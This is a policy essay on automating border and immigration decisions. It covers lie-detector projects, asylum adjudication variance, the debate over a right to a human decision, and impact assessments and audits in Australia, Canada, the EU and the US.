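Breyer, a German Pirate Party politician who later sat in the European Parliament, sued the EU's research agency in March 2019 for documents on iBorderCtrl, the EU-funded lie detector project. The agency said that disclosure would harm the partners' commercial interests. In December 2021 the EU's General Court ruled that the public could see passages about the reliability, ethics and legality of such technology in general. However, the agency could still withhold information on iBorderCtrl's own tools, including their false positives and the risk of discrimination, to protect commercial interests. Breyer appealed, and the Court of Justice rejected his appeal in September 2023.

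With an IT expert's help, Breyer also made the blacked-out passages of one document legible. *EU project iBorderCtrl* (2021) reports that the partners had written that legal reforms might be necessary before border authorities could use their results, and had planned to approach lawmakers. The Commission's position, reported in *High-tech lie detector used at Europe borders face scrutiny* (Bacchi, 2021), was that nobody expected the project to deliver a finished product. Both statements may be true, but the partners clearly hoped that their results would eventually be used at borders.

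### High-risk, but not banned

The AI Act bans systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety purposes. It has no such ban for borders, where point 7(a) of its list of high-risk uses classifies lie detectors and similar tools as high-risk.

The European Commission's guidance says border tools need strict rules because the people concerned are often vulnerable and depend on the authorities' decisions, which makes accuracy, fairness and transparency especially important. That would be an equally good reason for a ban, and the guidance doesn't explain why the legislators stopped short of one. AlgorithmWatch suspects that they wanted to leave room for systems like iBorderCtrl. More charitably, they may have left the question to other laws. The Act's recitals state that listing a polygraph as high-risk does not make its use lawful, so an authority would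 still need a legal basis in other law.

The Commission's examples of systems covered by the point include the credibility indicator for second-line checks and a system that analyses a visa applicant's voice during an interview. In both, an officer conducts the interview and the machine only adds an indicator, so a lie detector counts as high-risk even when it makes no decision. The point does not cover software that only transcribes or translates the interview, or tools that write neutral summaries. A program that locates facial landmarks to make a recording easier for staff to review may be exempt if it infers nothing about deception. iBorderCtrl's software also began by locating the face and eyes, so the classification depends more on a tool's purpose than on its technique.

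Critics reply that human oversight can't fix a tool that doesn't work. An officer who sees a score of 48 out of 100 can check it only against her own impression of the traveller, which the tool was supposed to improve on. Ella Jakubowska of the digital rights group EDRi told Bacchi that expressions differ between cultures and among people with certain disabilities. Patrick Breyer wants the law to forbid even developing technologies for more surveillance and control of citizens. Chatham House more moderately suggests a ban or moratorium on tools whose workings nobody can explain, until better methods of explanation exist.

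These critics would disagree about a lie detector that worked. Minkin and Brandner argue that such a tool has to beat human experts to be worth using. They cite research in which untrained people were right 54% of the time and trained parole officers 76.7%, slightly above the best results for iBorderCtrl's detector. A much more accurate tool would answer their objection, so a ban based on it should include the standard of evidence for lifting the ban. Rinaldi and Teo object to the scrutiny of people's minds, which greater accuracy might make worse. Authorities would lose little from either kind of ban as long as these tools are still being tested.

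### What full human review would cost

Opponents of the wider rule point out that human decisions are opaque too. An officer can write that she is "not satisfied" that a visitor will leave, and nobody can see her actual reasons. A colleague might have decided the same file differently. Defenders can answer that a court or supervisor can at least question her, although she may give an explanation that she put together afterwards.

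The objection about workload is more serious. Suppose ten million people a year apply for an ETIAS authorisation and an officer spends five minutes on each. That would take about 833,000 hours, or some 520 full-time officers. At €80,000 a year each, they would cost about €42 million, which the EU could afford because the €20 fee would bring in €200 million. But in five minutes an officer can do little more than confirm that no database has a match, which is hardly a hearing. A half-hour review would take more than 3,000 officers and cost about €250 million, mostly to examine people about whom there is nothing to decide. Trained officers are also scarce, and asylum seekers with difficult cases would wait longer if the new posts drew staff away from them. Chatham House itself thinks fair machine triage could speed up asylum claims, which would benefit both refugees and governments.

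One reply is that the state should hire more people. If it claims the power to turn someone away, it should pay for a proper decision, as it pays for judges. This argument is persuasive for asylum, where a mistake can lead to someone's death, but much less so for the teacher from São Paulo, who would rather get her authorisation in a minute than have an official consider her as an individual.

The other reply is that the state should refuse people on fewer grounds. More than a third of the refusals that the EES recorded in early 2026 were of travellers who had not sufficiently justified their visit. If the law allowed refusal only for something definite, such as a forged passport or an entry ban, officers would have far fewer doubtful cases and could consider each one carefully. Governments that want tighter borders are unlikely to agree. The change would also weaken the argument for having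 a person decide every case, because definite grounds are the easiest for a machine to check.

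## The view that machines should decide more, refusals included

Supporters of wider automation start with refusals that require almost no judgement, such as when a border guard finds a traveller's passport on a list of stolen documents. If a machine applies the rule at least as well as the guard, they see no reason to make a person confirm the refusal. They would also drop human confirmation in harder cases wherever a machine turned out to judge better. Legal scholars have made most of the argument, and technology companies make a milder version. Governments have been more cautious. Even Australia, whose law lets a computer decide on the immigration minister's behalf, leaves visa refusals to its officers.

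### How much officers differ

At a busy passport desk, an officer may have less than a minute for each traveller. She gets tired towards the end of a shift and may hold prejudices she has never noticed. The officer at the next desk might admit someone she would send to a second-line check, but the two officers' decisions are hard to compare because no traveller goes to both desks.

American asylum adjudicators can be compared because clerks assign cases to officers and judges at random. Two adjudicators in the same office who each handle many applicants from the same country should therefore approve similar shares. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) examined about 400,000 decisions, from asylum officers up to the federal appeal courts, and found that approval rates often differed greatly. In Miami's immigration court, Colombian applicants had a 5% chance of success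 with one judge and an 88% chance with another.

Suppose those two judges saw the same mix of cases. Their approval rates differ by 83 percentage points, so they would have disagreed about at least 83% of the cases. If every case has a right answer, one of them is wrong whenever they disagree, so their error rates must add up to at least 83%, an average of more than 41% each. Tossing a coin would give an error rate of 50%. These judges were the extremes of a large court, and a typical pair would do better. Still, half of the Miami judges had approval rates for Colombians that were more than 50% above or below the court's average.

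Asylum officers, who make the first decision on most claims, also varied widely in how often they approved them. In one regional office, 31 of 52 officers approved Chinese applicants at rates more than 50% above or below the office's average, and individual rates ran from 0% to 68%. Haste does not obviously explain the variation, because supervisors reviewed every proposed decision and the offices held four hours of training a week.

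The judge's background seems to matter too. *Asylum grant rates by judge's gender and previous work experience* (Pickens, 2019) charts figures from the same study, in which female judges granted asylum in 54% of cases and male judges in 37%. Judges who had worked for non-governmental organisations granted it more often than average, and former government staff less often. Differences between the courts where the judges sat may explain part of these gaps.

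The researchers later analysed 383,000 asylum-office cases from a fourteen-year period, according to Temple Law School's *Ramji-Nogales Publishes Asylum Adjudication Study*. In *Early Predictability of Asylum Court Decisions*, Sagun, Şirin and Chen were able to use machine learning to predict judges' final decisions early in a case. They regard this as another sign that applicants may not get equal treatment.

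These figures are a strong criticism of human adjudication but a weaker argument for machines. They show that many adjudicators must have been wrong, but not which ones, and a program trained on all their decisions would learn the mistakes too. Some offices were also fairly consistent. In another region, only 3 of 42 officers were far from their office's average for Chinese applicants, although the measure used, a 50% deviation, makes that office look slightly more consistent because it is harder to reach when the average is high. That office approved 72% of its Chinese applicants, while the inconsistent office approved 15%, so officers can agree with their colleagues and still disagree with those in another office.

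Ramji-Nogales and her co-authors proposed better training and more effective, independent appeals, not machines or quotas for adjudicators. Stephen Legomsky, an immigration law scholar whom the *Stanford Law Review* asked to respond, warned against drastic remedies and thought some inconsistency might have to be accepted, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Repairing the U.S. asylum system*.

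Supporters of automation have a better argument, which is that an automated rule is easier to test than an officer. An authority can take 10,000 old files, change only the applicant's nationality, run them again and count how many outcomes change. It can't do this with an officer, who would recognise the files and probably take more care during a test. If the rule fails, staff can correct it everywhere at once, whereas retraining 500 officers takes months and may not work. But a rule that refused everybody would pass this test. To measure errors, the authority needs cases where it knows the right answer. It can confirm that a passport was stolen by asking the country that issued it, but it can't confirm that a visitor intends to go home.

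### Whether people have a right to a human decision

Opponents of machine refusals often say that people have a right to a human decision. The best-known version is in Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not bind every state body or apply to criminal and security investigations.

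In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) concludes that nothing justifies a general right to have a human decide. He limits this claim to decisions that a state makes in large numbers, with enough past data to predict well.

Huq thinks accuracy can't justify requiring a human decision, because machines are sometimes more accurate. In 2018, under community pressure, Flint, Michigan, gave up a highly effective program for finding defective water pipes and went back to human judgement, which found far fewer. Huq is also not persuaded by the applicant's interest in taking part and being given reasons. People design the machine, choose its data and set its goals, so he thinks the real disagreement is about when people should be involved.

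Another objection is that a machine judges people by statistics about others. Huq replies that the contrast with human deciders is probably too sharp, since they do not always have evidence about the individual either. An officer who doubts a young man because young men often overstay is also relying on statistics, and probably worse ones.

Huq takes more seriously the wider concern that automation makes state power easier to use, so the state may use it more. He thinks audits and direct limits on power would deal with such problems better than a right that individuals must each claim for themselves. That may be true of welfare or policing, but at a border the officer's time is one of the few practical limits on how many people a government refuses, and most of those people cannot vote for other limits.

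Huq tentatively suggests replacing the right to a human decision with an enforceable right to a "well-calibrated" machine decision. Statisticians call a tool well calibrated if, for example, 10% of the people it rates at 10% risk turn out to be real cases. Huq uses the term more broadly, to require that the tool not rely on flawed training data and that it meet the industry's common standards of performance. The second condition would not protect travellers much against lie detectors, because performance is poor across that industry.

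Cary Coglianese and David Lehr had reached a compatible conclusion in *Regulating by Robot* (2017), arguing that American agencies can use machine learning within existing constitutional limits. American courts decide how much procedure someone is due by weighing that person's stake in the outcome, the risk of a wrong decision, the likely value of further safeguards and the government's interest. A machine's greater accuracy counts in its favour under this test because it lowers the risk of a wrong decision. In *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review, Coglianese later endorsed Huq's suggestion that people should insist on better decisions, whether humans or machines make them.

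Other scholars draw different conclusions from similar doubts. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, finds that the right has failed at everything it was meant to do, from ensuring accuracy to protecting dignity, but wants to strengthen human agency by other legal means. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, argue that deep flaws in human decisions don't mean machines would do better, because decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations.

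Huq partly agrees with this last point. He excludes decisions that have an ethical component, and those for which the state has too little data or no outcome it can sensibly measure. Asylum decisions probably fall under all three exclusions, and judgments of a visitor's credibility fall under at least one. He was writing before language models could give reasoned answers to ethical questions, so his technical reason for excluding those questions is weaker now. Someone must still have the authority to answer them for the state, and improving the models doesn't settle who that should be.

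### How Australian law lets a computer decide

Statutes usually give powers to office-holders, so a law with the words "the minister may grant a visa" does not obviously allow a program to grant one. Australia dealt with this in 2001 by adding section 495A to its Migration Act, according to LSJ's *Computer says no*.

The *Migration Act 1958* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2021) lets the minister arrange for the use of computer programs, under the minister's control, for any purpose for which the minister may or must make a decision, exercise a power or comply with an obligation under the "designated migration law". The minister is "taken to have" made whatever decision the program makes. A visa granted without any person looking at the application is therefore legally the minister's own grant, which also affects who is liable if it is wrong.

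Section 495A does not distinguish between approvals and refusals, but it applies only to provisions that count as designated migration law. In Parliament of Australia's *Question Taken on Notice* (2012), the immigration department told a senator that the section covered SkillSelect, the system for inviting skilled migrants to apply for visas, because the power to issue invitations came from a designated provision.

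Only the minister in person can use some of the Act's other powers. Several of these let the minister override an official or a tribunal and refuse or cancel a visa on character grounds, in the national interest (Federal Register of Legislation, 2026). If an official or tribunal has given someone's visa back, the minister can in some cases cancel it again without having to give the person a hearing, because the rules of natural justice do not apply.

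In practice, Australia uses section 495A much as Canada uses its own statute. The Department of Home Affairs told The Koala News that it had used computer-assisted processes for more than 20 years, including to grant student visas, but "never" to refuse a visa (*Home Affairs confirms computer assisted processing used in student visa system*). It also uses "risk settings" to decide how closely to examine a group of applications, but does not publish the criteria.

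A machine can do serious harm without refusing anyone. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025) describes "Mr D", who had applied for protection in Australia and was living there on a temporary bridging visa.

1. One division of a tribunal set aside the department's refusal of protection and sent the case back for a new decision.
2. Another division then found that it had no jurisdiction over him, because the first had already dealt with his case.
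3. The department's records gave the second finding without the reason for it.
4. In October 2023 an automated process cancelled his bridging visa, as if he had never made a valid appeal.

Mr D's employer suspended him, and his family lost its only income for over two months. The program had acted on an incomplete record. The department already had the information that would have shown the mistake, but officers didn't check it and turned down two new applications. The department told him that nobody could review its decisions. His third application succeeded.

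The department's statement about refusals is consistent with this case, because the program cancelled a visa Mr D already had rather than refusing him one. A country that wants people to make all the harmful decisions needs a rule that covers cancellations as well as refusals.

Reform so far has concentrated on automated decisions across the whole government. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) summarises a consultation on a common framework, and in July 2026 the government gave the Attorney-General the job of developing one, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) presents the private member's bill she introduced that September. The bill would require human oversight and the power to override the machine in high-risk decisions, and would create a right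 to fast review. Separately, a Privacy Act duty to tell people about automated decisions starts on 10 December 2026, according to MinterEllison's *OAIC seeks feedback on automated decision-making* (2026).

Parliament also amended the Migration Act in March 2026, but on a different subject. Nandan (2026) explains in *Migration Amendment Act 2026* that the minister can now temporarily stop certain holders of valid temporary visas from travelling to Australia. A person makes that decision, but it can keep out a whole group without anyone considering any member's case.

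### Clearing travellers before they arrive

Automation is spreading faster at airports, where it is mostly used for approvals. East Midlands Airport introduced passport-free gates for British passport holders on 6 October 2026, and all major UK airports are due to have them by early 2027, according to *AI, Immigration And The Data-Driven Border State* (2026) by the law firm Withers.

The new gates compare a traveller's face with a gallery of the British passengers due to arrive that day, rather than with one passport, according to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, which cites British newspapers. If the gate doesn't recognise her, she scans her passport, which she still needs to board the plane. If that fails too, she goes to an officer. Searching many photographs creates more chances of a wrong match than checking one. The head of the UK's Border Force said before the launch that the change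 could speed up border checks by 25%. Privacy campaigners object that facial recognition is full of errors and that the law doesn't protect people's privacy.

Companies want to remove the gate as well. SITA, an aviation technology company, launched its Border Flow Lane in September 2026. Authorities assess enrolled travellers before they fly, and cameras confirm their identity as they walk through the hall, though officers could still stop anyone. Case reports in *Taking the stop out of border control* that SITA claims the lane can be up to eight times faster than conventional eGates and that more than 75% of travellers could be cleared before departure.

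In *Border capacity is becoming a policy decision*, SITA's Camilo Cárdenas limits the second figure to eligible travellers, more than three quarters of whom continue without a stop in the company's modelling. If half of all arrivals were eligible, three quarters of those eligible travellers would be 37.5% of all arrivals.

Cárdenas points out that early clearance already works on a large scale. By his figures, American officers abroad cleared more than 22 million air travellers in the 2025 fiscal year, and Saudi officials cleared 388,694 pilgrims at airports in 10 countries. Officials carried out those checks, though, so the examples are better evidence for deciding earlier than for automating decisions. He also maintains that governments would make every decision and automate only its execution. But clearing a traveller by software under a general rule is itself an automated decision.

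The design appeals to governments mainly because they could change who is eligible overnight, widening the group for a football tournament and narrowing it after a warning. But a traveller who walked through in March might have to queue in April because an official had changed a setting, and nobody would have to tell her why. She would still see an officer, though, as at an eGate.

### Shared errors, exceptions and discretion

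Applying a rule consistently does harm when the rule is wrong. IDM's *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands* reports that in August 2025 Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman found the automated cancellation of thousands of job seekers' income support to have been "contrary to law". The system cancelled payments without considering the job seekers' circumstances. The International Ombudsman Institute's *Automation* (2025) describes the case in its headline as one where the system was not updated after the law changed.

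Inconsistent officers at least give people a second chance. Suppose that officers wrongly refuse 10% of good applicants, each independently of the others. If everyone who is refused applies again and gets a different officer, only about 1% of good applicants will fail twice. If a fixed rule wrongly refuses 10%, the same people will fail every time. (Bad applicants benefit from the second chance too.)

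Supporters can reply that a shared error is easier to correct once somebody has found it. The Australian employment department paused the cancellations and began reviewing every affected case, whereas no authority could easily trace everyone a prejudiced officer had refused over ten years. But this argument depends on regular checks, because a faulty rule refuses similar people alike, so none of them would become suspicious from seeing a similar case accepted.

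Fixed rules also miss unusual facts. Suppose a woman whose entry ban expires tomorrow lands tonight to donate a kidney to her brother. An officer with the power to make an exception might let her in, but a rule that only compares dates would not. iTnews' *Gov asked to explain automated decision plans in migration, biosecurity* quotes an Australian Senate committee's warning that plans to automate migration decisions could restrict an official's discretion by "inflexibly applying predetermined criteria" to cases that deserve individual judgement.

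People can be inflexible too. The Commonwealth Ombudsman examined requests for refunds of Australian visa fees, including some for applicants who had died or become too ill to travel, and found that officers had used their discretion narrowly and applied key terms strictly. A machine instructed to pass unusual cases to a person could do better, but it would have to recognise those cases, and travellers would need a way to explain their circumstances to it.

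Grounds for refusal that depend on discretion, such as an unconvincing reason for a visit, are harder to automate. An authority would have to replace the officer's judgement with a fixed test, such as a minimum bank balance, or let a model make the judgement. A fixed test would change what the law requires of visitors, so legislators should decide on it openly. If a model made the judgement, the authority could not check how often the model's refusals were wrong.

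This leaves refusals on definite grounds, such as a stolen passport or an entry ban. Automating them at an airport would save little, because the traveller is already there, an officer can confirm the match in a few minutes, and somebody has to deal with her afterwards anyway. Automating them for online applications would save more, because applications arrive in large numbers and the applicant is still at home. A machine refusal there would be defensible if it named the record behind it and let the applicant quickly reach a person with the power and time to open the file, which Mr D could not do for two months.

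## The view that institutions, not individual reviewers, should do the overseeing

A rule that a person must make all refusals, or every decision, protects travellers only if that person can tell when the machine is wrong. Ben Green, a technology policy scholar at the University of Michigan, argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021) that people mostly can't. He uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment a system produces a particular result, such as an officer's review of an ETIAS hit. He would instead put the main burden on the agency, which would have to show, before using a tool, that the tool suits the decision and that staff can check it effectively.

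### Why Green distrusts the reviewer

Green collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals on government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, as the GDPR does. Another 14 stress officials' freedom to depart from a tool's advice, and the remaining seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

An agency can get round a ban on solely automated decisions by having an officer click "confirm". Freedom to disagree with the tool helps only if people disagree in the right cases, and Green concludes from experiments and court records that they usually don't. American judges, for example, often overrode risk scores to detain defendants the tool would have released, and were harsher on Black defendants than on white ones with the same score. None of the policies that call for meaningful involvement defines it. They generally call for a reviewer who understands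 the tool, but explanations of a tool's output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong.

The way agencies use prediction tools is a reason to expect this. An agency usually buys a tool because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to catch its mistakes, which is harder than making the predictions.

Green also thinks the policies' aims are confused. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld one man's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same sentence without the score. But a score is useless if it may never change a sentence, and if it may, the court should have decided whether it was good enough to do so. The same argument applies to the "supplementary credibility indicator" that an officer might see during a second-line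 check.

Human oversight then makes a bad tool look acceptable. Green gives the example of Austria's employment service, which praised the algorithm it used to sort job seekers as objective and precise, but called it a mere "second opinion" when defending it from critics. This lets an agency take credit for the tool and leave its staff to take the blame.

Most of this evidence comes from laboratories, courts and police forces, and not all of it supports Green's argument. Green cites a study in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their tool's errors. The analysts who review airline-data hits in the EU also clear most of them. Nobody has shown that they clear the right ones, but they can at least compare a name and a birth date with a record. Green's argument is much stronger for officers who see only a risk score, because they have nothing comparable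 to check.

### What the agency would have to prove

Green doesn't want to abolish human judgement or ban all algorithms. He would have agencies begin with "red lines", uses that are wrong however accurate the tool becomes, among which he puts police facial recognition. For other uses, the division of work depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how far tests support the tool. Applied to the border, with examples that are not Green's, the scheme looks like this:

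| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Trustworthy tool** | The machine mainly decides (matching a passport number with a list of stolen passports) | People decide, with the tool's help only if tests show that it improves their decisions (picking out routine visa applications) |
| **Untrustworthy tool** | People mainly decide, with the same condition on the tool's help (matching a face with a blurred photograph) | People decide alone (judging honesty from a traveller's face) |

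The agency must test officers and the tool together, because a good officer and a good tool may still perform badly together. Developers would first run quick, cheap experiments with members of the public, then experiments with the officials who would use the tool. The agency should assume that oversight will fail until the experiments show otherwise. After launch, it would record when staff override the tool and check those records for racial disparities.

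The agency would also have to publish its case and win approval from the public or an elected body. Green's model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's permission to use surveillance technology.

This last step fits a city better than a border, where most of the people affected have no vote. The nurse's sister in Amsterdam could comment on a proposal, as could airlines and immigration lawyers, but the voters might still approve a lie detector for foreigners. The red lines would have to protect the nurse, so it matters a lot whether a court can enforce them against a popular government.

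### What a reviewer needs from her employer

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) supervises the EU's own institutions, including Frontex, whose staff will check ETIAS hits. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) raises many of the same doubts as Green but places more trust in individual reviewers, because they can still stop a harmful result before it takes effect.

The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research by Sterz and colleagues. To meet them, an officer checking an ETIAS hit would need a way to clear it, access to the record behind it, freedom to clear it without fear for her job, and a wish to get the case right. Her employer controls most of these conditions.

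Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups. The rules let advisers change the result, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidelines, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent people demands to repay welfare benefits based on crude income matching, staff had targets for the number of notices they issued, and many passed notices on without checking them properly. Better on-screen explanations would not have helped much in either case.

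Where staff rely heavily on a tool's recommendations, the EDPS wants the agency to treat the tool as if it decided alone, even if a person signs off on the decision. It also wants regular external audits. One such audit found that Spanish police followed a domestic-violence risk tool in 95% of cases. To interpret that figure, an auditor has to know what officers would have decided without the tool, because they ought to agree with a good tool most of the time.

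### Canada's impact levels

Canada has had a form of institutional oversight in place since 2019. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a department to complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before it puts an automated decision system into service. It applies to tools that assist officials as well as those that replace them.

The questionnaire in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 items that measure risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 that measure what the department is doing about the risk, worth up to 77. A department that earns at least 80% of those 77 points deducts 15% from its risk score. The result, as a share of the maximum risk score, determines the impact level. The table shows the levels with some of the duties that applied in 2024.

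| Level | Share of maximum | Expected effects | Who may decide | Who must approve the system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | Up to 25% | Reversible and brief | The system alone | Nobody |
| II | 26–50% | Probably reversible and short-term | The system alone | Nobody |
| III | 51–75% | Hard to reverse and continuing | A person makes the final decision | The department's deputy head |
| IV | 76–100% | Irreversible and permanent | A person makes the final decision | The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

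At every level, the department must test for bias before launch, monitor the results and tell people how to challenge a decision. Other duties, such as staff training and expert review, increase with the level. Amendments in June 2025 strengthened testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

Even a department that gave the worst possible answer to every question about the system's impact would score only 52 points, or 31% of the maximum. Without points from other areas, the system would be at level II, where a person doesn't have to make the decision. The questions about data are worth slightly more, at 55 points.

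The deduction for safeguards can also remove the duty to have a person make the final decision. A system that scores 96 risk points, or 57%, is at level III. If the department has good enough safeguards, the score falls to 81.6, or 48%, and the system drops to level II, where that duty doesn't apply. Green might accept this if the safeguards were proven to work, but the department earns the deduction by answering a questionnaire.

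### The visitor-visa tool

One product of this process is IRCC's tool for visitor visas. It picks out simple applications, such as some from people Canada has approved for a visit in the past ten years, and sorts the others by complexity, according to IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022). Like the visitor-record tool, it approves only eligibility, and an officer decides the rest of the application.

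Nalbandian (2021) records in *Using Machine Learning to Triage Canadas Temporary Resident Visa Applications* that the department was already running three such systems by 2020, including one for online applications from China and one for those from India. IRCC published its impact assessment for the overseas tool on 21 January 2022. Three days later, it announced that the tool would now help sort and process all visitor-visa applications from outside Canada (IRCC, 2022).

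IRCC's *Q-1772* (2023), a reply to a parliamentary question, gives the tool's impact level as II. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023), which used an earlier version of the questionnaire, also gives level II for a similar tool for work permits inside Canada, with 52 points for risk and 35 for safeguards. Level II is plausible for a tool that can only approve part of a case, but it underrates the harm that delay can do to people with complex files.

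Level II required an expert review, a plain-language notice to applicants and documentation for staff, but it did not require an officer to make the final decision. IRCC has chosen to have officers make it, so the directive permits more automation than the department uses.

The expert review is the weak part. The catalogue entry for IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022) includes a report that the National Research Council, a federal research body, prepared in 2018, before the directive existed and more than three years before IRCC extended the tool to all overseas applications. According to the entry, the review does not cover everything in the directive. An old review is better than none, but it can't show how officers behave with the tool now that it handles far more applications.

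### European and American assessments

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act will also require a public authority to complete a *fundamental rights impact assessment* before it first uses most high-risk systems. This duty has been postponed to December 2027. The authority must describe how and how often it will use the system, which groups the system may affect, what harm they may suffer, how people will oversee the system, and what happens if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It must then notify a supervisory authority of the results.

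This comes close to the written justification Green wants. However, the authority only has to describe its human oversight, and doesn't have to prove that it works or get anyone's approval. Border authorities register their high-risk systems in a part of the EU's database that the public can't see, and even that entry leaves out the summary of the rights assessment.

American rules put more weight on testing. In April 2025 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which defines a federal AI system as *high-impact* if its output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on people's rights or safety. The memorandum required agencies to test such systems before use and to write an impact assessment, reviewed by someone in the same agency but outside the development team. Agencies also had to monitor the systems, train their operators, and provide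 human oversight and a way to appeal. They had a year to comply or stop using the system.

An agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements, however, if they would increase risk overall or seriously obstruct important work. Small pilot projects can also be exempt, and the memorandum does not cover national security systems. Agencies can also argue that a system falls outside the definition. A flag that sends a traveller to secondary inspection may disrupt her trip, but the agency can say that the officer's interview was the principal basis for whatever followed.

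### Audits by blind re-decision

Blind review of sampled files can test a tool's approvals and show how the tool affects officers' judgement. An agency could draw 1,000 visa files at random from the 200,000 it finished in a year, remove the tool's output and the original outcome, and give each file to two officers who work separately. The EDPS similarly recommends that two people assess the same live case without seeing each other's conclusions.

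The second officer's decisions measure how often officers ordinarily disagree. If the two officers differ on 12% of files and each differs from the original outcome on 13%, the tool has probably changed little. If each differs from the original on 25%, ordinary disagreement doesn't explain the gap, and the agency should look at which files account for it.

A more direct test is to hide the tool's flag from officers in a random half of new cases. If they refuse 20% of applicants when the flag is hidden and 30% of a similar group when it is shown, the flag is causing the extra refusals. The test doesn't show whether those refusals are right, and at a border there is often no way to find out.

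Airport X-ray screening offers another method. Threat Image Projection, which the EDPS recommends as a model, inserts pictures of fictional weapons into the stream of real images and immediately shows the operator whether she caught them. A visa office could do the same with invented applications that carry a wrong recommendation. The agency would then be able to measure how often its reviewers catch mistakes without harming real applicants.

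Random samples are poor at finding rare faults. If a rule mishandles one applicant in 2,000, perhaps because of how it reads certain surnames, there is about a 61% chance that a sample of 1,000 will include none of the affected applicants, though the fault would affect around 100 people a year. The EDPS suggests checking more files where the risk is high or the tool's confidence is low. That helps if the tool's confidence is low in the cases it mishandles, but it may not be low for the surnames.

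### Who checks the agency

The most common complaint about institutional oversight is that the institution mostly oversees itself. In Canada the department answers the questionnaire and, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, selects its own reviewers. If it doesn't know the answer to a question, it must choose the option with the lowest score, so not knowing about a risk makes a system look safer. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Phase 1 of Stakeholder Engagement on the 3rd Review of the DADM* records that people the government consulted for a review of the directive wanted a public register of systems, stronger oversight and better assessments.

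Supporters can reply that people can at least check a published answer. A journalist can compare it with what applicants experience, and the 2018 review is easy to criticise because IRCC had to disclose it. The Treasury Board can also impose consequences on a department that breaks the directive. But a department has little reason to look hard for faults in a tool it has already paid for, so an outside auditor should choose the sample and publish the results. The EDPS cites a related suggestion by the legal scholar Johann Laux to keep overseers from growing too close to the agency by limiting or rotating their terms.

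Exemptions are harder to defend. IRCC's eTA software was exempt from assessment because of its age. IRCC also lists sorting tools for study permits, some work permits and visitor-visa applications from inside Canada as needing no assessment, since a tool that only assigns files to officers neither makes nor recommends a decision. That is reasonable for a tool that matches French files with officers who read French, but much less reasonable for one that sends "complex" files to a slower queue. Proponents of institutional oversight should want a short assessment of every sorting tool, and a full one wherever a tool sorts files into groups that are handled at different speeds or with different scrutiny.

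Green's burden of proof is also one-sided. He asks the agency to prove that the tool works before using it, but nobody has proved that the officers decide well, and the American asylum figures suggest that some of them don't. Delaying a good tool for two years of experiments would harm the people whom officers wrongly refuse in the meantime. The fairest answer is to test officers with and without the tool in the same experiment and keep whichever arrangement does better. This would fit Green's method, though the results might sometimes favour less human involvement than he expects.

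Finally, a system can pass every audit and still treat someone wrongly. If a tool handles 99.9% of a million travellers correctly, it fails 1,000 of them, and the high average does not help the nurse. The EDPS makes the same point about samples, since an error may go unnoticed if it affects someone outside the sample.

Institutional oversight therefore needs a person who can reopen a single case, but her job differs from that of the reviewer Green distrusts. She sees only disputed cases, where mistakes are probably far more common than in the general queue, and the traveller can tell her what the machine missed. Mr D, whose Australian visa a program wrongly cancelled, needed such a person. An agency could be required to show before launch how quickly someone in his position would get a proper answer, and to publish the actual waiting times afterwards.

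## The view that cargo can be released and selected mainly by machine

Customs services already let software release most goods, and hardly anybody objects. Supporters of this fifth view include the customs services and the World Customs Organization (WCO), the intergovernmental body they belong to. They think a machine may release consignments on its own and choose which ones officers inspect. The view is compatible with any of the other four, because someone who wants an official to decide every visa may be content for software to release cargo.

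### Why customs can't look at everything

In 2025, 5.8 billion low-value parcels entered the EU, according to the European Parliament's *Deal reached on Union Customs Code reform*. Checking each one for a minute would take about 60,000 full-time officers. Larger consignments are fewer but take much longer to check. *DATE* (Kim, Tsai and colleagues, 2020) cites anecdotal reports that customs offices in developed economies can inspect at most 5% of imports. The rest will go through unopened whether officers or machines choose what to inspect, so customs services want to choose well.

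Trade law also pushes them in this direction. Article 7.4 of the World Trade Organization's Trade Facilitation Agreement, set out in the TFA Database's *Measure 7.4*, directs members to concentrate controls on high-risk consignments and speed up the release of low-risk ones. Members may add random checks but must avoid arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination. Article 46 of the EU's 2013 customs code, in *Title I General Provisions*, is more specific and requires controls other than random checks to be based primarily on electronic risk analysis.

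The moral argument for this view is that goods have no right to be heard and are not hurt by being suspected. Article 7.4 lets customs select goods by country of origin. Sorting travellers by nationality is one of the most disputed practices at borders, but a customs service can hardly ignore where goods come from, since tariffs, sanctions and controls on animal disease all depend on it.

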